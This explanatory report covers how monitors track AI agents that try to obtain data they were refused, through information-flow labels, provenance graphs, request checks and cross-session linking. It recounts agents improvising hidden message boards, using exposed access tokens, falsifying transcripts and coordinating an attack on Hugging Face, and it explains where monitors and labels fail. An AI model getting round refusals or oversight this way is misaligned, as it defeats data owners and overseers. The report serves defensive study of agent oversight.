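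The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret, and one rule: anything made from a secret item is secret, even if its other ingredients are public. In 1976, Dorothy Denning generalised such schemes with a structure called a lattice. Here, a lattice is a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If an agent makes z from x and y, then z gets the join of their labels, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes as:

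label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful version in which a label lists the people who may read the data. The join of two labels keeps only the people on both lists. In the payroll case, Ana, her current manager and the payroll office may read her salary record. If the payroll office and all managers may read the team's budget, a note based on both documents may go only to Ana's current manager and the payroll office.

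Labels can also record how far to trust data, and then one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Both kinds of label only get stricter as a run goes on. To loosen one, somebody has to declassify the data, which means deciding that it may go to more people than its label allows.

### Following data and recognising it elsewhere

An overseer can use labels for two jobs. The first is to track data that the agent has read, so that the data doesn't reach the wrong person. Tracking can start when the agent reads the data, because the software can attach a label to the result of the tool call.

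The second job is to recognise refused data when it reaches the agent by another route. A refused call returns no data to label. If the agent later opens a saved copy of the payroll file, the tracker can recognise it as refused data only if the copy already has the right label. The access owner therefore has to label the original, and every program that copies or summarises it has to pass the label on.

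In the payroll case, the server refuses to show Ana's record to an agent working for a different manager, but a reporting tool saved a copy last month. A second agent reads that copy and the team's budget, and writes a summary of what the move would cost. The first agent puts the summary's figure in its final report.

| Place | Permitted readers, if the label survives | How the label can get lost |
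|---|---|---|
| Ana's record on the payroll server | Ana, her current manager, the payroll office | The server checks accounts but attaches no label to the data |
| The saved copy | The same three | The reporting tool writes a plain spreadsheet to a folder that all managers can open |
| The second agent's summary | Her current manager, the payroll office | The message between the agents contains only text |
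| The final report | Her current manager, the payroll office | The document format has no place for a label |

If every label survives, a monitor can raise an alert when the summary reaches the first agent, because the manager that agent works for isn't a permitted reader. But if the reporting tool drops the label, the copy appears to be open to all managers, and no later step restores the label. The second agent correctly combines the labels it receives, but all managers may read the budget too, so the report passes the final check.

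Newer systems try to close some of these gaps. *AOHP* (2026) tracks data in the operating system, so that a label follows a value when software copies, changes or combines it. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels across messages between agents and across retrievals from storage. A model's explanation can't remove a label in *SafeFlow*, so the second agent couldn't clear its summary by calling it harmless. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also describes SPIDES, which labels the elements of a web page and checks the labels before a browser agent types or clicks. All of these systems need a correct label to start with, so they would treat a restricted spreadsheet that had lost its label like any other spreadsheet.

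### Three systems and what they cost

Developers built the best-known systems mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. These systems are only partly suited to an agent that looks for refused data on its own initiative, but their tests show how much work an agent can still finish under label checks.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels messages, tool results and the arguments of tool calls, and checks the labels before each tool call. When a result would make the label of the agent's context stricter, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. An agent could then send Ana her payslip without the salary entering its context. To get information about the hidden text, the model can query a second model that has no tools.

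CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest", a description that is hard to compare with the figures for the other systems.

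*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, which its developers later renamed FORGE. The software keeps a provenance graph of the run, with a node for each message, tool call and result, and an edge from each node to every later event that may depend on it. An operator writes rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases, and the software applies them before each action. One rule marks an event as containing a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on a marked event. Because the rule refers to itself, the mark can pass through any number of steps.

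Both teams tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo. This benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack). The figures below are for runs without an attack, and Costa and colleagues' figures are unweighted averages over the four settings.

| Test | Agent and checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% |
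| Costa and colleagues | Ordinary agent, label checks | 41.9% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES, label checks | 50.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Ordinary agent, no checks | 83.7% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Same agent, FIDES's policy | 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Same agent, rules for individual actions | 62.5% |

The 33.2 percent comes from a test in which Palumbo and colleagues applied the FIDES policy to an agent that could not hide data in variables, so it is not a result for the full FIDES system. Their own rules check whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from, so an agent can still take some actions after reading an untrusted page. Both policies reduced successful attacks from 14.1 percent to below 1 percent, so the looser rules gave up little security in this test.

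Tracking may reduce task completion less with better models. In the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with the reasoning model o1, which made better use of the variables. The effect on completion also depends on the policy. On a customer-service benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues enforced the company's rules on three newer models. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for retail tasks. The agents had to follow those rules to succeed, so blocking a mistake could help them finish.

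None of this directly measures how tracking refused data affects an agent's performance. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data from the model, not confidential data. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator wouldn't know in advance which fields matter, and would probably label too many or too few.

### A graph that includes denials

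FIDES and PCAS follow data that tools return, which leaves out what an agent learns from a denial. Chinaei addresses this gap with the Agentic Reference Monitor, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. It keeps a provenance graph with four kinds of node:

- a tool call;
- an item of data that a call returned;
- a single field of such an item, such as the email address in a contact record;
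- a denied action.

One kind of edge links a call to the data it returned, and another links data to a later call that uses it as input. A third links a field to its record, so that fields in the same record can have different trust levels. The fourth, a counterfactual edge, links a denied action to the next tool call. Nobody can observe whether the denial influenced that call, so the monitor treats the call as influenced.

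The monitor ranks data on a scale of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. A call's trust is the lowest level found anywhere in its history:

MinTrust(call) = the minimum trust of all data the call depends on, directly or through earlier calls

By default, the monitor blocks a call if this minimum is below "trusted tool output". It also blocks any call that a counterfactual edge connects to a denial.

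Chinaei tested the monitor on three constructed attacks. In the first, an agent is denied access to a system's password file and then sends an email saying the file exists. In the second, an agent reads an untrusted email about a money transfer, passes the text through a formatting tool, and sends the result to the finance department. In the third, an agent writes to an address from a contact record whose name field is trusted but whose address field is not. The graph version blocked all three, while a flat baseline that only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the run missed them all. Each check took less than a millisecond.

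Chinaei designed each scenario so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, and deliberately kept the baseline minimal. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would catch a real agent, since the scenarios didn't use a language model. Chinaei also didn't measure a false-positive rate, and acknowledges that the rule about the next call may flag harmless calls.

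That rule is a serious problem for monitoring refusals. After the payroll server refuses an agent, the best thing the agent can do is write to the payroll office and ask for the figure. If the agent does so straight away, the monitor blocks the message, just as it would block an agent that opened the saved copy.

Honest responses to a block can be common, as one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests shows. Agents in a system that studies the side effects of medicines needed a supervisor's approval before they could query a US database of drug labels. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With enforcement, the monitor blocked 40 attempts, and the agents asked for approval and tried again. All 15 runs ended with the correct answer. Chinaei's rule would have blocked any request for approval that came straight after a block.

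The effect may be even larger. In Chinaei's published algorithm, blocking the linked call creates a new denied action, which gets an edge to the next call. If the algorithm is taken literally, a single denial could stop every later call in the run. Chinaei seems to expect a smaller effect, because Chinaei warns that the rule can miss an influence that only appears several calls later. For example, an agent might list the contents of a folder after the refusal and then open the saved copy.

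More precise methods for tracing causes would not fully solve this. Chinaei discusses systems that rerun an agent with and without a suspect input to see whether its behaviour changes. In a rerun of the payroll task without the refusal, the honest agent would not write to the payroll office, and the other would not open the saved copy. The refusal caused both actions, so knowing that it influenced a call does little to show whether the call was legitimate.

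The trust scale is also of limited use here because it measures whether data is reliable, not who may have it. A salary from the company's own reporting tool would probably count as trusted output, so the minimum-trust rule would allow it. For refusals, linking a denied action to any later call that returns data within the refusal's scope, however many steps later, would make more sense. The refusal record could define that scope. This approach would not flag the message to the payroll office, but it again requires a label on the saved copy.

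### How labels spread

Labels can also spread to text that doesn't need them. A language model reads its whole context before each reply, and nobody can reliably tell which parts it used. A cautious tracker therefore gives the reply the join of every label in the context. If the agent reads Ana's salary to answer one question, its next message gets the salary's label too, even if that message is about office furniture.

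This happens quickly. Suppose a single agent makes 20 tool calls, and one of them, at a random position, returns secret data. That call and all later ones carry the label, which is 10.5 calls on average, or 52.5 percent of the run. If four calls at random positions return secret data, the first is at position 4.2 on average, and an average of 84 percent of the run carries the label.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far the arrangement of several agents can limit the spread of sensitive labels. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls without a language model. Each simulated agent permanently kept the strictest label it had encountered, including labels on data it only passed along. The researchers counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

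Labels spread least when agents could send data directly to the agent that needed it. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than when agents had direct links. Across nine layouts, the correlation between the density of links and the spread of labels was as strong as −0.96, although nine is a small sample. Using more agents also reduced the spread, because each had its own context, but it created more links to monitor. If every agent can write to every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190.

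Gathering the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread in every layout. A company could apply this by letting only one agent read payroll data. Even the best layout did not stop the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need ways to declassify data. Their measure is a proxy for lost work, because a labelled call isn't necessarily blocked. A company that labels every call but blocks only emails to outsiders may lose very little work.

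Narrower labels can reduce the damage. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone, so that it needs only their labels. However, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that methods that run a model several times, or that hide data in variables, slow agents down considerably. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels, which would state how much information an output contains about each labelled source. This would require the same estimates as measuring progress towards a refused fact, and they are hard to make for free text.

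A FIDES policy can also depend on how much an answer could reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may allow it but block a paragraph. This works well against hidden instructions, which are hard to fit into one bit. It is riskier for a refused fact, because an agent can ask again and combine several one-bit answers to work out Ana's salary band.

The most reliable way to loosen a label is probably to have the access owner approve a particular release. An example in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why the approval has to be specific. A user approves a reply, but the approval covers the agent's next message whatever it contains, so an injected instruction can make the agent send private data first. If the user approves the exact text instead, the agent can't send anything else. The payroll office would therefore approve a specific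 figure for a specific manager rather than give the agent general permission to report on pay.

Dongol also explains why an operator can't demand perfect secrecy. Noninterference, the classical standard, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secret data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free would fail this test while doing its job. Dongol proposes a weaker standard, which compares an agent with a version of itself that never obeys injected instructions. But a monitor that denies every call would pass that test, so operators need to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

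### Data that carries no label

Even a well-labelled system can miss some flows of information. Palumbo and colleagues' software tracks only the channels its developers connected to it. If an agent writes a program that opens its own network connection, the graph may not include what the program fetched. FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not everything an agent's choices reveal. If an agent books pay reviews only for people who earn more than 75,000, anyone who sees Ana's booking can infer that she earns more than that, although the booking doesn't contain her salary.

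Inference is a harder problem. The agent is allowed to read both averages from which it can calculate Ana's salary. Each average has a label that permits the manager to read it, so the join of the two labels also permits her to read the salary. The join rule relies on the assumption that a result is no more sensitive than its most sensitive input, which is false here. An operator could add a special rule for this pair of averages, but only if someone foresaw the combination.

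A model may also have learned the refused fact in training, for example from a leaked salary list, or it may guess correctly. In both cases the fact enters the run through the model's own output, so the graph has no labeled source for it.

A label on refused data is therefore better evidence than the lack of one. If the agent is refused Ana's salary record and then opens a copy labelled as that record, an overseer knows what it obtained and from where. If the final report gives her salary as 80,000 without a label, the agent may have calculated the figure, guessed it, or read it in a spreadsheet that lost its label. The payroll office can confirm that the figure is right, but it can't tell from the figure alone how the agent got it.

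## How can a monitor tell when an agent asks someone else for what it was refused?

If an agent reports Ana's salary as 80,000 without citing a source, it may have asked someone for the figure. Whether that was wrong depends first on whom it asked.

In the payroll case, a message to the payroll office is an appeal, because the office owns the information and can reconsider. A message to the manager or the agent's operator is an escalation. The manager can drop the salary from the estimate or raise the matter with the payroll office, but she can't lift the refusal herself. A message to a colleague who can open the payroll file but has no right to share it is an improper request. Even if the colleague shares the salary, the agent still has no permission to have it.

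If a colleague opens the payroll file for an agent that was refused it, the server's log shows only an ordinary access, because the colleague's account has technical permission to open the file. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which software enforces, from organisational delegation, which depends on assignments, reviews and convention.

### The confused deputy

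In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it stored usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had access to the folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

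Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The company let it write statistics, and the customer let it write debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. He proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer without rights to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

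*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a test for when an AI agent has acted as a confused deputy. The agent has done so if it used its own access to a resource to serve a request from a user who had no access. In the paper's example, a user who is barred from the personnel database asks an agent with administrative access for all employee salaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between two agents, where the second treats the first agent's request as authorized.

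This test would flag too much if applied to refusals, because the payroll office also has access that the agent lacks, so a successful appeal to it would meet the same conditions. A monitor needs a third condition, that the party asked has no right to release the information to this requester. It should also not assume that the party was confused, because a colleague who knows about the refusal and sends the salary anyway has knowingly broken a rule. In that case, the overseer may want to speak to the colleague as well as correct the agent.

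Agents make the problem harder than it was at Tymshare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that authority may pass through people, operators, subagents and services. In its example, an agent that may only read invoices passes a request to a finance agent without mentioning that limit. The service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and carries out the request. Information about a refusal can also fail to reach later agents and services if the first agent doesn't mention it.

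### Four features of a message

A monitor can check four features of each request:

- Does the addressee have authority to release the information? The refusal record should name who may lift the refusal. A list of accounts that can open the file is no substitute.
- Does the agent disclose the refusal, either in this message or earlier in the same conversation?
- Is the stated purpose true? The monitor can compare it with the user's instruction.
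- Has the operator approved the channel for this kind of request?

Here are five invented messages the agent might send after the payroll server refuses to give it Ana's record. The manager is considering moving Ana to her team, and the company bans sharing salaries in chat.

| Message | Authority | Refusal disclosed | Purpose true | Channel approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the payroll office: "The server refused me Ana's record. My manager wants to know what moving Ana to her team would cost. May we have the figure?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
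| Message to the manager: "The payroll server refused me Ana's record. Should I ask the payroll office or use the published salary band?" | Yes, over the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Message to the manager: "Could you please send me Ana's current salary so that I can finish the estimate?" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chat message to a colleague: "Payroll refused me Ana's record, but you can open the file. Could you paste her row here?" | No | Yes | None stated | No |
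| Email to the payroll office: "I am preparing Ana's yearly pay review. What does she earn now?" | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first two messages need no alert. The polite request for Ana's current salary is the easiest to miss, because it goes to the agent's own user and gives a true reason. But it doesn't mention that the payroll office refused to give the agent the figure. If the manager doesn't know this, she might get the figure from a colleague and unknowingly help the agent get around the refusal. The omission could be innocent, for instance if she saw the error herself. A sensible first response is for the monitor to show her the refusal before she answers.

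The message to the colleague discloses the refusal, but the colleague still has no right to share Ana's salary. The message about the pay review goes to the right office but gives a false purpose. If the office answers, it has approved a disclosure for a pay review that the agent isn't doing. A monitor should therefore consider which features a message fails, not just how many it passes. A false purpose or a recipient without authority is enough to justify a review, while an unapproved channel alone may only need a correction.

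### What agents asked for in May 2026

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in describes a real sequence of events that can be used to test these features. It begins on 8 May with the impossible spreadsheet task. An agent failed to reach the linked files through the internal package server but happened to leave a file there.

On 12 May, the agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it. It left a note on the package server that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

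On 13 May, an agent from the same training experiment needed the same file. It had internet access, and when public searches failed, it used a Hugging Face user's access token already exposed online. The same day, other agents found notes on the package server and added their own, using the shared login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. These notes grew into the much larger message boards of June and July.

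On 26 May, agents in an unrelated piece of research requested a particular file from two Hugging Face datasets. They then used exposed tokens to write to the site and set up a relay to the wider internet. At 21:07 UTC, they checked their access to two gated datasets, which are open only to approved users, and submitted access requests for both.

| Act | What the four features show |
|---|---|
| 8 May: trying to reach outside files | Nothing, because the agent asked nobody |
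| 12 May: the note | No addressee with known authority, no explanation of why the file was unavailable, no stated purpose, unapproved channel |
| 13 May: using an exposed token | Nothing; a check on credentials would catch it |
| 13 May: adding more notes | Unapproved channel; the rest depends on each note's text |
| 26 May: the access requests | The site's normal procedure for reaching someone with authority; purpose and disclosure unknown |

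The monitor should flag the note of 12 May, but mainly because of the channel it used. OpenAI's timeline describes the file as missing from the evaluation, so perhaps nobody had refused to provide it. The same question might have been acceptable if the agent had asked it through the collaboration tool OpenAI provides for its agents. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through that tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise other channels.

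The access requests resemble a proper appeal, but OpenAI doesn't give their text, and they may have come from a stranger's account. A monitor should therefore check both the sender's identity and the stated purpose.

The channel check also has to cover places people don't usually think of as channels. OpenAI illustrates behaviour it saw in training with a made-up web address on a shared page that contains one agent's answer to a test question and a request for another answer. A monitor that checks only email and chat would miss it. In one of the training runs that produced the main model involved in the break-in, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

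### Does the agent that receives the request notice?

An agent with access to private records could be a second safeguard if it recognised improper requests. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated offices. An employee asked an assistant a planning question. The assistant could search only a public staff directory, so to answer, it had to ask a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security that could read full records. The employee was entitled only to the public fields and never asked for private ones.

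Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. All ten models leaked at least once, and four leaked every time. The specialist could have asked the assistant who the employee was and what that person was allowed to see, but it never did. In the 30 personnel runs, pay details never reached the employee, but performance ratings did 21 times. Guo and colleagues' agents likewise protected the most obviously sensitive details best.

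Ma and colleagues deliberately made leaks likely by telling the specialist to give complete answers and trust its peers, and by giving it no information about the employee's permissions. When they sent those permissions with the request, none of 20 further runs leaked. All 20 still produced an answer, but the test of usefulness only looked for a relevant keyword, and the retest used a single model.

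A specialist that doesn't ask about permissions is also unlikely to learn that the payroll office has already refused the requester. Passing the requester's permissions along with the request helps when both parties are agents on the same system, but a chat message to a human colleague won't include them unless the operator's software adds them.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, told one agent to extract private information from another across 100 scenarios, whereas nobody in Ma and colleagues' simulation was trying to obtain secrets. They scored each run from 0 percent, if nothing leaked, to 100 percent, if the other agent leaked every sensitive item in its first action. They also had language models search for better tactics and defences on five training scenarios, then adapted the results to the 100 test scenarios. The figures below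 are for GPT-4.1 mini in both roles. Where they tried two versions of an attack, the table shows the stronger.

| Tactic of the asking agent | Instruction to the agent asked | Average leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Maintain high privacy standards | 31.2% |
| Claim that the person consented, often with false urgency | The same | 49.4% |
| The same | Confirm consent with the person concerned | 6.5% |
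| Fake a consent message from that person | The same | 32.4% |
| The same | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 4.9% |

The faked consent came from the asking agent's own email account, which should have shown it was fake. Zhang and Yang also tried this tactic on a live Outlook account, with GPT-5.1 as the agent asked. It accepted the fake in three of five trials and flagged it as suspicious in the other two. Five trials are far too few to estimate a rate, and all the models are now old. But the results suggest that telling an agent exactly what to verify works better than telling it to be careful. In the simulations with plain requests, using a stronger model for the agent asked made more difference than using one for the agent asking.

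In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers interact with live agents for two weeks. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. In this second case, the request followed a refusal, but it came from a person rather than an agent. The study collected individual failures but did not measure how often they happen.

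These experiments give little reason to rely on the receiving agent to catch these attempts. It may notice an explicit request for a secret, but ordinary-looking requests often succeed. A monitor on the asking agent's side is better placed because it can see the earlier refusal. It can also check whether a claimed consent message exists and which account sent it.

How often agents try to use another agent's access may depend on the options their software shows them. Kanchi had agents compete on a shared system where they could interfere with each other's work. When the software didn't list interfering as an option, none of three models did it in any of 12 conditions with 52 runs each, although the tool was always available. When the software listed the option, described its benefit, and rewarded agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs and GLM-5 in 18.

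In a similar test, two newer Claude models never interfered with another agent's work in 100 runs. They mostly cited the harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their own assignment. If that was their real reason, they might be less reluctant to ask for information, since a question rarely looks harmful. This is speculative, because Kanchi studied agents that changed another agent's work, not agents that asked for data. Her two defences blocked every act of interference but did not detect agents that exaggerated the urgency of their own work. An agent that gave a false purpose for a data request could get past permission checks in much the same way.

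### Requests that leave no record

Every check so far works only if the monitor has a message to read. Suppose the agent tells the manager, "The estimate still needs Ana's salary." The manager asks a colleague about it in the corridor and types 80,000 into her next instruction. The trajectory shows a user supplying a number, which users often do. It doesn't show that a colleague was involved, or that the colleague had no right to share the figure.

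An operator can reduce the problem by limiting its agents to channels it records. If an agent can make phone calls, the operator can keep transcripts where the law allows. But these records don't include conversations between people, or messages that another company's agent sends on that company's systems.

Even when conversations are recorded, a monitor that reads each channel separately could miss the connection between a refusal in one and a request in another. An agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues missed a similar connection. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name, the agent detected the deception in their existing channel but did not take it into account in a new private channel.

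When the request is missing, the monitor can still look for its result. If the refused figure appears in a user's message soon after the refusal, the software can show the user the refusal and ask where the figure came from. The user may have had the figure legitimately all along, so its appearance isn't evidence of an improper request. The reliability of the answer also depends on the user's honesty and memory.

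## How can scattered attempts be linked across sessions, agent copies and accounts?

Suppose the payroll office refuses to give an agent Ana's salary on Monday, and on Tuesday another agent opens a saved copy of the payroll file. Monday's run ends with an honest report that the figure is unavailable. Tuesday's run shows an agent reading a spreadsheet that its account is allowed to open. A monitor that reads one run at a time will clear both, because neither run contains both the refusal and the second attempt.

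The second agent might be running in a new session that the manager started to ask again. It might also be one of many copies that the operator started from the same model, or run under a different account. It may have no information about the refusal, so a link between the two runs doesn't prove that it was trying to evade anything. But without the link, nobody will investigate whether it was. Brown and colleagues' ordinary monitor missed most of the cyberattacks spread over several accounts because it lacked such links.

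### Seven linking keys

A linking key is a logged attribute that two runs share. Matching on any key can miss real links or produce false ones.

| Key | What the runs share | How it misses a link | How it suggests a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A login | The agent or user switches accounts | A whole department uses one account |
| Credential | A password, token or key | The agent finds a second credential | The operator gives many runs the same one |
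| Parent task | The instruction they started from | Someone words a new instruction for the same purpose | Hundreds of copies do the same innocent task |
| Refused object | The record that one of them was refused | The agent works the fact out from other records | Authorised people use the record every day |
| Distinctive text | Odd names or phrases | The agent rephrases | Copies of one model write alike |
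| Timing | Actions close together | The second attempt comes weeks later | The operator started the runs as a batch |
| Shared storage | A place where one writes and another reads | The agents exchange files elsewhere | Everyone uses the folder |

In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could not use credentials to link attempts, because its agents shared a credential for the package server that did not identify which run had made a request.

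Comparing text can also mislead, because accounts may look linked when they only share a subject. ISD's *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024) grouped human editors by the meaning of their edits. Some groups contained sock puppets, which are accounts that one person runs under false identities. One group had five, three of which were known to belong to a single user. But most groups probably reflected the subject the editors wrote about. Two agents that both write about engineers' pay could look linked for the same reason.

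The refused information, such as Ana's salary, is probably the best key to match first, because it is the only one tied to the refusal itself. Two runs can share an account or a turn of phrase for unrelated reasons. Once two runs match on the refused information, a second key, such as account or phrasing, helps to show whether they belong together.

### A shared register of refusals

To match runs by refused object, an operator needs one place where every session's monitor can look up earlier refusals. This register would hold the refusal records, along with the session, account and parent task of each refused agent. It could work like this:

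1. When an agent receives an access refusal, its monitor adds a record to the register.
2. When any agent makes a tool call, its monitor checks whether the call or its result concerns an object in the register. The methods for recognising reworded queries apply here too.
3. If something matches, the monitor checks the requester, purpose and duration in the record. An agent working for a payroll clerk can then open Ana's record every day without causing an alert.
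4. If the refusal covers the new request, the monitor judges the run as if the refusal had happened in it.

On Tuesday, the monitor would find Monday's refusal as soon as the agent opened the saved copy, provided the monitor could detect that the spreadsheet contained salaries. The software could also show the agent the refusal and whom to ask, which would help an honest agent stop in time.

A register of refusals lists what the organisation most wants to protect, so agents should not be able to read it. It can also spread errors. If a monitor mistakes a technical fault for a refusal, the false entry affects every later session in which an agent seeks the same data. Each entry therefore needs an expiry date and someone who can delete it.

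### Counting sessions that touch the same record

A register does not help if nobody recorded the first refusal or if the agents collect their information before anyone refuses them. An operator can also count how many sessions touch each record and look for counts that are too high to be chance.

Suppose 200 sessions run in a week, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of touching Ana's record for innocent reasons. The operator should expect one session to do so. This week, eight did. If the sessions are independent, the chance of eight or more is

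P(8 or more) = sum over k from 8 to 200 of C(200, k) × 0.005^k × 0.995^(200 − k) ≈ 0.0000092

or about 1 in 100,000. C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of 200.

That sounds conclusive, but the operator is watching many records and would have been just as struck by eight sessions at any of them. With 10,000 records that all have the same innocent rate, the choice of threshold makes a large difference:

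| Alert when this many sessions touch a record | Chance for one record | Expected false alarms per week, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35% | 35 |
| 6 | 0.056% | 5.6 |
| 7 | 0.0077% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.0009% | 0.1 |

At a threshold of eight, the operator should see a false alarm about once every eleven weeks. That frequency depends heavily on the innocent rate, which the operator has to estimate from past logs. If the true rate is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, expected false alarms rise from 0.1 to about 10 a week.

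The assumption of independence is even more fragile. Suppose the company announces a reorganisation, and 20 managers give their agents the same budgeting task. Each agent has a 50 percent chance of needing Ana's record for it. The chance that eight or more sessions touch her record is then about 92 percent, although nobody has done anything wrong. If popular tasks affect just ten of the 10,000 records in this way, they add about nine false alarms that week.

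The operator could count all sessions with the same parent task as one. An alert would then require seven of the other 180 sessions to touch the record, which has a chance of about 1 in 25,000. But this would also hide a group of copies working together on one task, which the operator particularly wants to find. Comparing each session with earlier sessions on the same task is better. The operator would then expect about eleven touches in the week of the reorganisation, so eight would look ordinary. A new task has no history, so a person would have to read a few of the runs.

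The test can rule out coincidence, but it can't distinguish agents that share an innocent task from agents that pass information to each other. To find out which it is, someone has to read the linked runs together and check whether the later ones followed a refusal or used something an earlier run left behind.

### Linking 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on its ExploitGym tests, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

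The investigators traced messages on the board to the agent runs that had written and read them. They had 1.2 million stored entries from the board that began with the same two letters, which the agents used to mark their messages. Many of these entries were fragments of files, and the whole set came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators also had about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to favour agents that had attacked. It later added a larger set from a simple text search for the board's location.

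To check their coverage, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had captured a little over 90 percent of the activity. These figures leave out some information that agents exchanged on other boards and outside services.

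Reading the runs together showed that some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful for the others. In a single transcript, this might look like a clumsy mistake. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

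The links were also easy to get wrong. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct the order of events. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case the team found was a small and obvious test. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to other AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of model access in six days. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

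This is still the most detailed evidence that linkage across transcripts can work on real agents. But it worked after the event, with the operator's cooperation, and when everyone already knew where the board was. A live monitor would start without these advantages.

*Colosseum* (2026) proposes a way to find collusion without relying on messages. It gives agents a joint task, such as dividing up a software team's work, where the best outcome for the whole group can be calculated. The audit then measures how far the agents' choices fall short of that outcome and whether a smaller group benefits. This could reveal collusion in a channel that nobody logs. But the best outcome of an ordinary session can rarely be calculated, and the method concentrates on single decisions, whereas a search for refused information usually takes many steps.

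### The signals OpenAI did not join up

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, beyond the first notes that agents left on its package server in May.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use such boards in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a scanning alert to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server as a message board | The test continued |
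| 5 July | After the package server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Nobody noticed a new board on the rebuilt server | The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July |

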